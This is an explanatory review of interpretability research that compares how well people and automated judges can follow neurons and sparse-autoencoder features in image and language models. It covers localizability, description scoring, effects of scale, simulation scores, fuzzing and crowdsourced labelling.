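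People don't click at random, either. Someone who doesn't know what the feature is will probably click on the dog and may score well, just as the rule about the main object did well in the experiment with covered photographs. The median score was between 0.71 and 0.86, depending on the model. Colin and colleagues don't report where people click when they haven't seen an explanation, so it is unclear how much of the score comes from understanding the feature.

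The scores also depend on the heatmaps. When Colin and colleagues rescored the same clicks with heatmaps from another method, HSIC, the median fell by 0.06 to 0.14, though the order of the models stayed broadly similar. They also spread the clicks over thousands of features, so each feature received fewer than two on average. This is a sensible way to estimate a model's average score, but it provides little information about any single feature.

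### Describing the feature

In the second task, the subject saw the same kind of explanation and wrote a short description of the feature. Colin and colleagues collected several descriptions for each of about 300 features per model. In the first version of their paper, they call the quality of these descriptions nameability and measure only how well the descriptions fit the images. In the later version, they call it semanticity and measure plausibility and agreement.

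Plausibility is the fit between a description and the images. To measure it, Colin and colleagues use CLIP, a model trained on pictures and their captions. It produces embeddings for both pictures and texts, and a picture and a fitting caption get similar ones. The researchers cut a small square around the hottest point of each of the nine photographs, and average the similarity between the description and the nine squares:

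plausibility = (1/9) × Σ similarity(description, square)

With the squares, descriptions of the relevant detail score higher than more general ones. For a feature that responds to a stingray's eyes, CLIP gave "stingray" and "stingray's bulging eyes" the same score, 0.312, on the full image, but 0.261 and 0.290 on the squares. Scores in the experiment ranged from about 0.13 to 0.35, and a description paired with images of a different feature scored 0.19 on average. The usable range is narrow, so a difference of 0.02 between two models is not negligible.

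Agreement is the similarity between different people's descriptions of the same feature, calculated from a language model's embeddings of the descriptions without using any images. If everyone writes "stingray" for the feature that responds to the stingray's eyes, agreement will be high even though nobody has noticed the eyes. Low agreement is also ambiguous, because people may have seen the same thing and described it at different levels of detail.

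A weakness of the plausibility score is that it relies on CLIP, which is one of the six models under test. If CLIP's features pick out the distinctions that its embeddings represent best, then descriptions of those features may score higher than equally good descriptions of another model's features. Colin and colleagues acknowledge that an outside scorer has biases and argue that using the same scorer for every model holds them constant, but the same scorer can still favour one of the models.

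They therefore scored all the descriptions again with six other models that link images and text. CLIP's own features ranked third of the six models under CLIP and fifth under BLIP, one of the alternatives, so the choice of scorer affects CLIP's position. However, there is little sign that scorers generally give their own features higher scores. SigLIP was also among the models tested, and its own features ranked last when it was the scorer. The two older models, trained on labelled images, had the highest scores under all seven scorers.

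All of these scorers were trained on captioned images, so they may make the same mistakes. If people correctly describe a texture that captions rarely mention, every scorer may give them a low score. The scorers may also give a high score to a description that is too broad. If a feature responds to the curve of a stingray's eye and not to eyes in general, "bulging eyes" would still fit all nine squares and score well. No scorer checks the description against the feature's activations on other images, so nobody would find out that most bulging eyes leave the feature inactive.

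## Whether larger and more capable models have features people can follow

Inception V1, also known as GoogLeNet, is the network in the first of these image experiments. It has 6.8 million parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) and was almost ten years old by 2023. Later image models are larger, learn from far more pictures and make fewer mistakes. Their features could also be easier to follow, in which case people will understand models better as models improve, or harder, in which case people will understand least about the models they rely on most.

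A new model usually differs from an old one in several ways. It may have more parameters, more training data, a different training objective (the quantity that training is meant to improve, such as the share of pictures labelled correctly) and greater capability (better performance on some task). Each of these could affect the features differently, so comparing two models shows the effect of one difference only if they are otherwise the same.

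### Why scale might help or hurt

Zimmermann and colleagues (2023) give two reasons to expect scale to help. The first is that a larger network has more units, so it has less need to represent several concepts with the same unit. If the two-neuron layer from the beginning had a third neuron, recipes, tennis and broken promises could each have their own. But a larger network may also learn more concepts. If the layer gained two new concepts along with the third neuron, it would be slightly more crowded than before, with five concepts in three neurons instead of three in two.

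Their other reason is that earlier work had found that models trained on larger datasets make decisions more like people's, including which images they get wrong. These models may rely on the same cues as people, in which case people should recognise their features. Similar mistakes don't prove this, since a person and a network can both misclassify a blurred photograph for unrelated reasons.

*Chris Olah's views on AGI safety* (Hubinger, 2019) describes a conjecture that predicts both effects. Olah, who led an interpretability team at OpenAI at the time, thought that very simple models are easy to understand. He thought somewhat stronger ones are confusing because they lack the capacity to express the concepts they need and use muddled versions instead. He expected concepts to become crisper as models approach human performance, and beyond that point to stay crisp but become alien to people.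 The dip in understandability between simple models and human-level ones is called the "valley of confused abstractions". A later forum post, *Is the "Valley of Confused Abstractions" real?*, calls this pattern a vague intuition and asks whether it applies to language models at all.

### Nine image models

An early way to compare networks was to count the units in each that match a concept on a fixed list. *Network Dissection* (Bau, Zhou and colleagues, 2017) did this for networks that differed in depth, width and training task. But Colin and colleagues object that a person may easily understand a unit that matches nothing on the list.

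Zimmermann and colleagues instead tested nine models with people, using the forced choice between two photographs. The models range in size from GoogLeNet, with 6.8 million parameters, to ConvNeXt-B, a recent convolutional network with 89 million. For both ResNet-50 and ViT-B/32, they tested a version trained on about a million labelled ImageNet pictures and a CLIP version trained on 400 million pictures from the web. They also tested a robust version of ResNet-50, trained to resist tiny changes to the pixels that would otherwise cause mistakes.

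They drew about 84 units at random from each model and had 30 people judge each unit. Over 1,900 people gave more than 130,000 responses. About 57,000 of these failed the quality checks, some 10,600 of them only because the worker had already taken part once.

People's scores hardly varied between the nine models when the references were photographs, and most of the differences were not statistically significant. The models' own accuracy on ImageNet varied much more, from about 60% to about 85%. No model was easier to follow than GoogLeNet, and people scored somewhat lower on the newest designs, ConvNeXt and the vision transformers. Models whose decisions more closely resembled people's were no easier to follow, which counts against the argument from human-like errors.

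How small a benefit of scale could the experiment have missed? Zimmermann and colleagues planned it to detect differences of 10 percentage points, which they regarded as large enough to matter in practice. In their pilot, the scores of single units had a standard deviation of 15 points. With 84 units per model, the standard error of the difference between two models is therefore

15 × √(2/84) ≈ 2.3 points

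and a gap of less than about 4.5 points could easily arise by chance. The experiment makes a large benefit unlikely within this range of sizes, but a benefit of two or three points would have gone unnoticed. The range is also narrow. The largest model has 13 times as many parameters as the smallest, while a vision transformer with 22 billion parameters, whose weights were not public, would have been about 250 times larger again. Zimmermann and colleagues think that more models would be unlikely to change the picture much.

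The comparison between the ImageNet and CLIP versions doesn't isolate the effect of data, because CLIP models learn to match pictures with captions instead of labels. More data could have helped while the new objective hurt, or the reverse. The later layers of the CLIP models were clearly easier to follow than the early ones, a pattern that was much weaker in the same designs trained on ImageNet. Zimmermann and colleagues suggest that training on very large datasets may make later layers easier to follow and early ones harder, which an average over all layers would not show.

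The robust ResNet-50 is the best evidence that the training objective alone can matter, because it has the same design as the ordinary version. People scored substantially higher on the robust version when the references were synthetic images. They still did better with photographs than with synthetic images, so the robust training may have improved the synthetic images more than the features.

### Correcting for elimination

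The ranking of the nine models may also depend on how easily people can answer by elimination. When Colin and colleagues subtracted the control scores, ResNet-50 went from 3 points ahead of ViT-B/32, a larger and newer model, to 3.4 points behind it.

The reversal is as uncertain as the original order. Each control score has a margin of error of about 2 points. For the original scores, the pilot's standard deviation implies a margin of about 3.2 points each. If these errors are independent, the margin for the corrected difference is

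√(3.2² + 3.2² + 2.0² + 2.3²) ≈ 5.4 points

and the difference itself is only 3.4. The data don't show which of the two models is easier to follow. Colin and colleagues ran the control for these two models only, so nobody knows whether a correction would reveal a trend with size among all nine.

### Six vision transformers

The clicking and describing tasks, which people can't answer by elimination, produced larger differences. Colin and colleagues used them to compare two supervised models, which learn to name the category of each picture, with four foundation models, which learn from broad data so that developers can adapt them to many tasks. Of the foundation models, DINOv2 and DINOv3 learn from pictures alone, while CLIP and SigLIP also learn from text. All the models are roughly the size of ViT-B except ViT-S, the smaller supervised model.

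Colin and colleagues showed every model the same 559 ImageNet pictures so that the features they tested would be comparable. They trained a simple classifier on top of each model and, for each picture, took the three sparse autoencoder features that contributed most to the classifier's decision. All features came from one layer at the end of each model. The researchers recruited about 440 people, kept the 377 who passed the checks, and analysed about 13,400 responses.

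| | ViT-S | ViT-B | DINOv2 | DINOv3 | CLIP | SigLIP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learns from | labels | labels | pictures only | pictures only | pictures and text | pictures and text |
| Localizability | 0.803 | 0.860 | 0.710 | 0.796 | 0.797 | 0.714 |
| Plausibility of descriptions | 0.274 | 0.273 | 0.259 | 0.260 | 0.266 | 0.253 |
| Agreement between descriptions | 0.493 | 0.519 | 0.433 | 0.458 | 0.440 | 0.443 |
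| Confidence (1 to 5) | 3.43 | 3.61 | 3.68 | 3.41 | 3.51 | 3.38 |

ViT-B scored higher than all four foundation models on localizability, plausibility and agreement. Its localizability is the highest whether the researchers score the clicks with heatmaps from RISE or HSIC. ViT-S also beats the foundation models on localizability with RISE, but it leads CLIP and DINOv3 by less than 0.01 and falls below both with HSIC.

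People were most confident about DINOv2, although it came last on both localizability and agreement, so a researcher who chose among these models by how clear their features seem would have picked one of the worst.

ViT-B and the foundation models have about the same number of parameters, so parameter count can't explain the difference between them. The best pair for judging the effect of size is ViT-S and ViT-B, since both are supervised. ViT-B, the larger model, scored 0.057 higher on localizability and 0.026 higher on agreement, with practically the same plausibility. This is mild evidence that size helps, but it comes from only one pair, and the sparse autoencoder for ViT-B had twice as many features in which to separate concepts.

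The remaining possible explanations are the training data and the objective, and the foundation models differ from ViT-B in both. Colin and colleagues attribute the gap to the foundation style of training in general, because it appears both with and without text. They suggest that such training may produce "superhuman" features, which work well for the task but make little sense to people. This would fit the last part of Olah's curve.

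The explanation may simply be that the labels in supervised training are categories people invented, so the training pushes the model towards human concepts. The experiment also selected the features that matter most for sorting pictures into ImageNet's categories, which is the kind of task the supervised models learned. A foundation model may have clear features for other purposes that this selection misses. To separate the explanations, researchers would need to train models with the same design on the same pictures but with different objectives, and select features without using the labels.

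### Correlations across six models

Colin and colleagues then looked for properties of the models that could explain the scores. Capability did not correlate significantly with any of the three measures. The correlations were between −0.48 and −0.60 for accuracy on ImageNet, between −0.54 and −0.77 for segmentation (labeling every pixel), and close to zero for perceptual grouping (deciding which parts of a picture belong to the same object).

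With only six models, a correlation needs to be stronger than about 0.81 to be significant at the 5% level, and a correlation of −0.60 has a 95% confidence interval from about −0.95 to 0.41. Colin and colleagues conclude that capability and interpretability are largely independent, but their data are also compatible with a strong trade-off.

They did find significant correlations for locality, the degree to which a feature's activation concentrates in a small part of the picture. They measured it on the heatmaps with the formula

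H = (√n − L₁/L₂) / (√n − 1)

where n is the number of pixels, L₁ is the sum of the heatmap's values (all taken as positive) and L₂ is the square root of the sum of their squares. In a heatmap of four pixels with values 1, 0, 0 and 0, both L₁ and L₂ are 1, so H = (2 − 1)/(2 − 1) = 1. If all four values are 1, then L₁ = 4 and L₂ = 2, so H = 0. With two active pixels, H is about 0.59. A feature that responds to dogs' ears would have a high H, and one that responds to outdoor scenes a low one.

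Models with more local features scored higher on localizability (correlation 0.91), plausibility (0.99) and agreement (0.82). Colin and colleagues suggest that a small highlighted area shows people what to look at, whereas diffuse highlighting leaves them to guess what the highlighted areas have in common. DINOv3, whose training explicitly encourages local features, scored about 0.09 higher than DINOv2 on localizability.

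However, the measures are not fully independent. The same RISE heatmaps determined a feature's locality, the score of each click and the small squares used to judge the descriptions, so an error in the heatmaps could affect all of them. Agreement between descriptions is scored without heatmaps, and its correlation was the weakest (p = 0.048). In a 2023 comparison of individual units, Zimmermann and colleagues found no reliable relation between how concentrated a unit's activation was and how well people did. But they studied neurons and used a different task, and a relation between the averages of six models need not hold between the units within one model.

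The other property associated with higher scores was agreement with people's coarse judgements of similarity, such as that a buffalo is more like a spider than like grass. Across the six models, agreement with coarse judgements from the THINGS dataset correlated at 0.84 to 0.85 with the three measures. A second dataset gave weaker, non-significant correlations of 0.6 to 0.71. Agreement with fine judgements, such as that two butterflies of different species look alike, showed no significant correlation. Colin, Oliver and Serre (2026) report the same pattern in *Can Human Perceptual Similarity Alignment Improve Interpretability in Visual Representations?*, but that study used the same kind of clicking task and involved largely the same researchers, so it is not an independent confirmation.

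The main text of Colin and colleagues contains 27 correlations of this kind. Even if none of the properties were related to interpretability, we would expect one or two of the 27 to pass the 5% threshold by chance. The correlation between locality and plausibility would remain significant after correcting for the number of tests, but the results for THINGS, with p-values of about 0.03, would not. Colin and colleagues call these figures rank correlations, but a rank correlation across six models without ties cannot be 0.91 or 0.99. They are probably ordinary correlations, which a single unusual model can change considerably.

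With only six models, other explanations can fit the results equally well. The sparse autoencoders reproduced about 71% of the variation in the activations of ViT-S and ViT-B, 80% for DINOv2 and 90% for SigLIP. The correlation between this percentage and plausibility, calculated from the published figures, is −0.94, almost as strong as the one for locality. Perhaps the supervised models look clear partly because their autoencoders left out more of what is hard to understand. Colin and colleagues reject reconstruction quality as an explanation because ViT-S and ViT-B have almost equal percentages but different localizability, and because they expected better reconstruction to go with higher scores, not lower ones. Reconstruction quality therefore can't account for every difference, but it may still contribute.

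### A survey of 835 models

Zimmermann, Klindt and Brendel (2024), in *Measuring Per-Unit Interpretability at Scale Without Humans*, replaced the people in the forced choice with a program that judges visual similarity, which let them score more than 70 million units in 835 image models. The average score per model ranged from about 0.80 to 0.91, where guessing gives 0.5, and GoogLeNet scored highest.

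In this study, models that classified ImageNet pictures more accurately tended to have lower-scoring units. The paper gives the correlation as −0.54 in its figure and −0.5 in its text. Accuracy therefore accounts for between 25% and 30% of the variation in scores between models, and many accurate models score well.

This conflicts with the rising part of Olah's curve, at least for neurons. He illustrated the rise by saying that InceptionV1 has more interpretable concepts than AlexNet, an older and weaker network. In the survey, InceptionV1 scores highest for interpretability, and more accurate models tend to score lower. The curve could still be right if concepts began to turn alien soon after InceptionV1, or if single neurons are the wrong place to look for concepts.

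Most of the difference between models came from their worst units. The best units scored about 0.95 in nearly every model, but the models whose units varied most also had a distinct group scoring just above 0.5, which suggests that people would have found those units almost meaningless. A model with a low average may therefore have many clear units and a minority of very unclear ones, rather than units that are all slightly harder to follow.

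The survey also offers some support for the argument about room. Units in wider layers, which have more units, tended to score higher. The correlation was 0.94 for convolutional and linear layers, but it was calculated from the averages of five groups of layers, and wider layers may also differ in depth. Zimmermann and colleagues (2024) take this as a hint that designers could make models more interpretable by widening layers instead of adding more layers. Two models with the same number of parameters could then differ in how easily people can follow them, so parameter count is too crude a measure of room.

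Existing models differ in design, data and objective, which makes comparisons between them hard to interpret. Zimmermann and colleagues also followed one ResNet-50 through 100 epochs, or passes through its training pictures, with its design, size, data and objective unchanged. The average score rose to about 0.93 in the first epoch, then declined while accuracy kept improving. They hypothesise that the network first learns simple detectors and later replaces them with more complex ones that separate the categories better but are harder to recognise. A simple detector might respond to the colour blue, which slightly raises the chance that the picture shows a fish. This is stronger evidence for a trade-off than the survey because fewer things change at once, but it comes from a single network.

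### Whether the results conflict

Sample size may be enough to explain why the three comparisons seem to disagree about capability. The nine models showed no relation when people saw photographs, the six vision transformers showed no significant relation, and the 835 models showed a negative one. With nine models, a correlation has to be stronger than about 0.67 to be significant, so a true correlation of −0.54 would usually go undetected. For the six vision transformers, the correlations with ImageNet accuracy were between −0.48 and −0.60, close to the result from 835 models.

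This agreement may be a coincidence, because the two experiments measured different things. The survey covered nearly all layers and scored neurons and convolutional maps, which are often polysemantic. If a capable model packs more concepts into the same number of units, its units will be harder to understand even if each concept would be clear by itself. Sparse autoencoders should remove some of this disadvantage. In a first exploratory test, however, Zimmermann and colleagues found no systematic difference in score between a model's original units and the features of two kinds of sparse autoencoder. This result makes polysemantic units less likely to explain the whole decline, although the test may have used poor autoencoders or an insensitive score.

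The choice of units also matters. Colin and colleagues tested only features that contribute strongly to classification, all from the end of the model. If capable models differ from weaker ones mainly in their worst units, and those units contribute little to decisions, this selection would miss most of the decline. In CLIP models, later layers are also easier to understand, at least for ordinary units, so testing only the last layer should have favoured CLIP. It still scored lower than ViT-B.

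The method could also produce part of the negative correlation. The program in the survey compares each query image with both the weakly and the strongly activating references, so it may succeed by elimination, as people do. In the control experiment, elimination helped people more with ResNet-50 than with the newer ViT-B/32. If it generally helps more with older and less accurate networks, their scores in the survey are too high and the decline is partly an artefact. Two models are too few to show whether it does. Running the program on the control items, with the strongly activating references replaced by uninformative ones, would take little extra work and give a baseline for every model.

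There is only weak evidence that capability by itself makes features clearer. None of the three comparisons found a positive relation between clarity and classification accuracy, and the largest comparison and the training run both suggest that features become less clear as accuracy rises. There is less evidence on parameter count. It had no visible effect among nine models, the larger of two supervised transformers had a small advantage, and wider layers may help.

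### Language models

Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023) compared language models of different sizes using an automated score for written explanations. In *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, they had GPT-4 write an explanation of what each neuron responds to. Another model then predicted the neuron's activations from the explanation, and the score reflected how well the predictions matched the real activations. The scores fell steeply as the model under study grew, according to *Automated Interpretability*, an overview by Bau Lab, an academic research group.

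The drop may have little to do with how well people could follow the neurons, because the score also depends on who or what writes the explanation. OpenAI's *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, a summary of the same work, reports that more capable explainers scored higher and that even GPT-4 wrote worse explanations than people did. If the explainer stays the same while the neurons become more complicated, the score will fall even if a careful person could still describe them. Scores also rose when the researchers trained models with a different activation function, the rule that turns a neuron's input into its activation, so a model's design affects the score independently of its size.

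Neurons may again be the wrong units. Bau Lab reports that neurons in one layer had an average score of 0.147, while a search for directions that are easier to explain found some with an average of 0.718. Because the search selected for high scores, 0.718 doesn't describe the layer's typical concept. But the result does show that a layer can contain directions that are much easier to explain than its neurons, even when the neurons are nearly impossible to explain.

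Researchers can use sparse autoencoders to compare features across language models of different sizes, but the result would depend on the dictionary size they choose. If the dictionary stays the same size as the model grows, each latent may have to cover a wider range of concepts, which would make explanations worse. If the dictionary grows too, the latents may become narrower and easier to describe simply because there are more of them. The people in Paulo and Belrose's intruder test judged latents from only one model, with 135 million parameters, so their scores can't show whether features become easier or harder to follow as models grow.

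## Predicting activations from a written explanation

In the intruder and forced-choice tests, people have to work out what the examples have in common. Here they read a written explanation instead, and the test is whether they can use it to predict what the unit will do on new inputs. Bills and colleagues automated this test in 2023 and ran it on all 307,200 neurons of GPT-2 XL, a language model from 2019.

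### Explain, then simulate

The procedure has three steps. GPT-4 first reads texts together with the neuron's activation on each token, and writes a short explanation such as "days of the week". It then receives only the explanation and some texts, and predicts the activation on every token. This step is called simulation because GPT-4 stands in for the neuron. Finally, a program calculates the Pearson correlation between the true activations a and the simulated ones s:

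r = Σ(a − ā)(s − s̄) / √(Σ(a − ā)² × Σ(s − s̄)²)

The sums run over the tokens of all the texts, and ā and s̄ are the averages. The result, called the simulation score, is 1 if the predictions rise and fall in exact proportion to the activations, and about 0 if they are unrelated. The score doesn't depend on the units, so GPT-4 can predict on a scale from 0 to 10 without knowing how large the neuron's activations get.

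Suppose a feature responds only to the word "Paris", but its explanation is "cities". On one sentence, a simulator that follows the explanation would produce these numbers:

| | She | flew | from | Paris | to | Rome | yesterday |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True activation | 0 | 0 | 0 | 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Simulated activation | 0 | 0 | 0 | 10 | 0 | 10 | 0 |

The averages are 4/7 and 20/7. The top of the fraction comes to 28.6, and the two sums of squares to 13.7 and 142.9, so

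r = 28.6 / √(13.7 × 142.9) ≈ 0.65

If the sentence had been "She flew from Paris yesterday", the same explanation would have scored 1.

### What the strongest examples leave out

Bills and colleagues scored each explanation on ten texts, five with the neuron's highest activations and five chosen at random. Huang and colleagues show how a wrong explanation can still score well. In their example, a neuron responds only to "2000", but its explanation is "2000 and 2001". The mistake lowers the score only if "2001" appears in the ten texts.

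The "cities" explanation benefits in the same way. Suppose 2% of random texts mention a city other than Paris, and none of the five strongest texts does. The chance that none of the five random texts does either is 0.98⁵, or about 90%. So "cities" gets a perfect score about nine times out of ten, even though it is wrong about every city except Paris.

People who rate an explanation against the strongest examples alone can't catch this mistake. Every example mentions Paris, so "cities" fits them all. To find the mistake, someone has to look for inputs that fit the description and check whether they activate the unit.

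The strongest examples also reveal little about weaker activations, as the forced-choice experiments with less extreme images showed. Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2025), in *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, found that explanations written from the strongest examples were often concise and accurate for those examples but missed the rest of the activation range. Explanations written from examples across the whole range were sometimes too broad to be informative.

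*Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them* (Chen, 2026) cites Bolukbasi et al. (2021) for the finding that a feature's explanation depends on the dataset searched for its top activations. In a collection of guidebooks, the texts that most strongly activate the "Paris" feature would be about the French capital. In a collection of celebrity news, they might be about Paris Hilton, and a careful reader would write "celebrities" instead of "cities".

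### Testing the explanation in both directions

An explanation has low precision if it covers inputs that don't activate the unit, and low recall if it misses inputs that do. EleutherAI gives the example of a feature that is active on "stop" after "don't" or "won't". The explanation "the word 'stop'" has high recall but low precision, because it also covers "stop" after other words. "The word 'stop' after 'don't'" has high precision but low recall, because it misses "stop" after "won't".

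Huang and colleagues measured precision and recall for 300 GPT-2 XL neurons whose explanations had simulation scores of at least 0.8. Only about 0.6% of neurons scored this high. To measure precision, they had GPT-3.5 list 20 words or phrases that fit each explanation and write a sentence around each one, then checked whether the neuron was active on them. To measure recall, they searched a large collection of text for passages that activated the neuron and had GPT-3.5 judge whether these fit the explanation.

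Average precision was 0.64 and average recall was 0.50. One neuron explained as "days of the week" was active on "Wednesday" in one sentence but not on "Thursday" in another. The "cities" explanation would do far worse on this test. If Paris were one of the 20 cities on the list, the explanation would have a precision of 1/20, or 5%, and a recall of 100%.

Huang and colleagues counted any activation above zero. This makes their recall test strict, because Bills and colleagues claimed only that explanations scoring 0.8 or more cover most of a neuron's strongest activations. But it makes the precision test lenient, because even a faint activation counts as a success. The failures on words that fit the explanation are therefore the more serious result. Within the group of 300, explanations with higher simulation scores did not have better precision and recall (the correlation was −0.1). Since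 all 300 scores lay between 0.8 and 1, the score may still be informative over its full range.

### Detection and fuzzing

Predicting a number for every token is slow and expensive. Paulo and colleagues argue that it is also unnecessary for sparse autoencoder features, which are inactive on nearly all text. Most of the variation in their activations is between zero and nonzero values, so a good explanation should above all separate the texts that activate the feature from those that don't.

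Detection and fuzzing test this more directly. Detection involves judging whether a text activates the feature. Fuzzing involves judging whether the marked tokens in a text are the ones the explanation describes. In activating texts, the marked tokens are those where the feature is active, and in the other texts they are tokens where it isn't.

Detection can't show whether an explanation identifies the right token. If the broken-promise latent is active on "promised", the explanation "the moment when a promise turns out to be broken" would still pick out the right texts. Fuzzing would reveal the mistake, because the marked words wouldn't match the explanation.

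Fuzzing can give a high score to an explanation that leaves out context. Suppose a feature is active on the word "the", but only in legal contracts, and the explanation is "the word 'the'". In the activating texts, every marked token is "the", so the judge accepts them all. In the other texts, the marks mostly fall on different words, which the judge rejects. The explanation therefore scores well without mentioning contracts. It would fail in detection, because nearly every English text contains "the". Paulo and colleagues therefore recommend using both tests.

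Neither test measures how strongly the feature is active, and both depend on the choice of non-activating texts. Suppose a feature is active on texts about Paris, but its explanation is "cities". If the non-activating texts are random and 2% of them mention a city, a judge using this explanation will accept all the Paris texts and correctly reject 98% of the others, for an average of 99%. If the non-activating texts were all about Rome, Cairo and Lima, the judge would accept them all, and the average would fall to 50%. Choosing similar texts matters here for the same reason as choosing a close intruder. Chen also found that a simple rule that doesn't use the explanation can get many stored fuzzing items right.

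### Features that miss texts they should respond to

Low precision may come from a bad explanation, such as "cities" for a feature that is active on all texts about Paris and no others. But the feature may also be active on only some texts about Paris, with no discernible pattern, in which case no short explanation can be accurate.

*Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity* (Tian, Tian and Hu, 2025) separates a feature's sensitivity from the quality of its written explanation by leaving out the explanation. The researchers show a language model 15 short texts that activate a feature and have it write ten new ones of the same kind. The feature's sensitivity is the share of the new texts that activate it. For the "Paris" feature, the model would see 15 texts about Paris and write ten more, so the sensitivity would be close to 1 even if the written explanation was bad.

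Most of the 2,061 features tested had high sensitivity. They came from a sparse autoencoder with about a million features, trained on the language model Gemma 2 2B. But of the 1,347 features with an automated interpretability score of at least 0.9, 82 responded to half of the new texts or fewer, including 23 that responded to a fifth or fewer.

Some of the 82 may have scored low by chance, since each was tested on only ten texts. A feature that responds to 80% of such texts has a 3% chance of responding to five or fewer out of ten. If all 1,347 features were like this, and the texts were independent, about 44 would score 0.5 or less by chance. But practically none would score 0.2 or less, so chance can't explain the 23 that did. The share of unreliable features could also be higher in the autoencoder as a whole, because Tian and colleagues excluded rare features and those that often failed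 to activate on shortened versions of their own examples. In the larger autoencoders, these rules excluded most features.

The new texts might have failed to activate a feature because they missed the concept, so Tian and colleagues had people compare texts with the feature's activating examples without knowing where each text came from. People rated 79% of the new texts that had failed to activate the feature as "indistinguishable" from the examples, compared with 83% of texts that did activate it. They judged only 62 of the failed texts, but they were clearly paying attention, since they rated every text written for an unrelated feature as unrelated or only weakly related.

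One known cause of such failures is feature absorption. A sparse autoencoder is trained to keep few features active at once, so when a text about algebra activates an "algebra" feature, a more general "mathematics" feature may not activate. Someone who has seen examples for the "mathematics" feature would have no reason to expect this. Tian and colleagues found that average sensitivity fell as autoencoders got larger, although larger ones usually get better interpretability scores.

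### A crowdsourced test on all images

In *Rethinking Crowd-Sourced Evaluation of Neuron Explanations* (2025), Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues set out to use human judgements to evaluate explanations of image-model neurons over the whole range of activations. The later version, retitled *Beyond Top Activations* (2026), has a larger experiment.

The score is again a Pearson correlation, but here the prediction for an image is 1 if the image contains the concept in the explanation and 0 if it doesn't. Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk supplied these labels. They saw 15 images at a time with an instruction such as "Select all the images that contain: ground beetle", and they could look up a concept they didn't know.

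Having three people label all 50,000 images at $0.004 per judgement would cost $600 for one explanation of one neuron. A small random sample is much cheaper but often useless. If 1% of images contain the concept, a random sample of 90 has a 40% chance of including none of them, in which case the correlation can't be calculated.

Oikarinen and colleagues therefore used importance sampling, which draws informative images more often and corrects for it. The correlation is an average, over all images, of the product of two standardised numbers, the activation and the presence of the concept, so images where this product is large affect it most. The researchers didn't know in advance which images contained the concept, so they used guesses from the image-text model SigLIP. An image that is 100 times more likely to be drawn than in a random sample counts for a hundredth as much in the average.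 The method reached about the same accuracy with 30 times fewer images.

They estimated that this, combined with a better way to pool the workers' answers, cut the cost of evaluating their 1,000 explanations from $108,000 to $720. In the later version, they estimated a smaller saving, about 40-fold instead of 150-fold.

### When the concept is rare

Pooling matters because the workers make mistakes. In a trial with five neurons and easily recognised concepts, such as lizards, Oikarinen and colleagues found that about 13% of individual answers were wrong. At that error rate, if only 1% of images contain lizards, most of the "yes" answers will be false.

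Out of 10,000 images, 100 contain a lizard and 9,900 don't. A worker with a 13% error rate says "yes" to 87 of the 100 and also to 1,287 of the 9,900. The share of her "yes" answers that are right is

87 / (87 + 1,287) ≈ 6%

A majority vote of three workers helps less than one might expect. If their errors are independent, the majority is wrong with probability

3 × 0.13² × 0.87 + 0.13³ ≈ 4.6%

The vote then gives a "yes" for about 95 images with lizards and 458 without, so about 17% of its "yes" answers are right. Workers probably also tend to make mistakes on the same images, such as a photograph of a newt. If so, the vote helps even less.

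These errors would make a perfect explanation look poor. For a neuron that is active on exactly the 1% of images with lizards, the explanation "lizard" should have a correlation of 1. It would get 0.21 using one worker's labels and 0.39 using the majority label.

Bayesian pooling replaces the vote with a probability. It starts from the chance that an image contains the concept before anyone looks at it (the prior), and updates this with each answer, taking the error rate into account. With a prior of 1%, three "yes" answers raise the probability to 75%, while two "yes" and one "no" raise it to only 6%. A majority vote would return "yes" in both cases. The prior can also come from SigLIP. If SigLIP gives an image a 50% chance of containing a lizard, two "yes" and one "no" raise the probability to 87%.

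The 13% is probably too low for the main experiment, which used harder and vaguer descriptions. *Beyond Top Activations* reports agreement between workers as Fleiss's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. Kappa was 0.40 in the trial, but only 0.27 and 0.19 for the two networks in the main experiment. Three of the researchers reached 0.77 when they labelled images from a similar trial. Some of the disagreement came from descriptions such as "Undetermined Selectivity", which don't specify what an image should contain.

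### Which explanations scored best

The main experiment compared five methods of explaining 100 neurons in each of two networks, ResNet-50 and the vision transformer ViT-B/16. In the later version, three workers judged each of 180 images per explanation. The table shows the average correlation over the two networks, first with the same prior for every image and then with priors from SigLIP.

| Method | How it finds an explanation | Same prior | SigLIP prior |
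|---|---|---|---|
| Linear Explanations | Fits concepts from a list to the whole range of activations | 0.114 | 0.213 |
| CLIP-Dissect | Matches activations with concepts using CLIP | 0.098 | 0.146 |
| INVERT | Picks the image category that best separates high from low activations | 0.081 | 0.132 |
| Describe-and-Dissect | A language model describes the strongest images | 0.085 | 0.104 |
| MAIA | A language model runs experiments on the neuron | 0.072 | 0.113 |

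Linear Explanations ranked first in both versions of the paper. Oikarinen and colleagues suggest that this is because it was the only method designed to fit the whole range of activations. The descriptions from the two methods based on language models were sometimes excellent, but they were often too specific and varied more in quality.

The size of the lead is less certain because the winning method uses SigLIP to choose its concepts. When the prior also comes from SigLIP, the score partly measures how consistent SigLIP is with itself. When every image has the same prior, the lead over CLIP-Dissect shrinks from 0.067 to 0.016 and is not statistically significant in either network. Using a prior from SigLIP 2 did not change the ranking, but SigLIP 2 is a newer model of the same family and may well share SigLIP's mistakes.

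All the scores are low, and the workers' errors are only part of the reason. When SigLIP labelled the images instead of the workers, Linear Explanations averaged 0.24 for ResNet-50 and 0.30 for ViT-B/16. Allowing it to combine several concepts raised these to 0.38 and 0.35. Many of the neurons are polysemantic (one ResNet-50 neuron responds to both trains and invertebrates), so a single concept can't describe them well.

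### Labelling a concept and understanding a unit

This experiment uses people's labels to measure how well an explanation fits a neuron. The workers didn't need to understand the neurons, and they never saw an activation or read anything about a network in the task. A worker who correctly finds every ground beetle has shown that she knows what a ground beetle looks like. If the neuron responds to shiny black objects, her perfect labels will give the explanation "ground beetle" a low score, as they should.

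To test whether a reader understands a neuron, researchers would have to ask her to predict its activations and score her predictions against the true ones. If she had only the explanation, she could do no better than it allows. For example, if a feature activates only on "Paris" but is described as "cities", a reader who predicts that "Rome" will activate it has understood the explanation perfectly but is wrong about the feature. She could discover the mistake only if she also saw examples, noticed that they all mention Paris, and trusted them more than the description.

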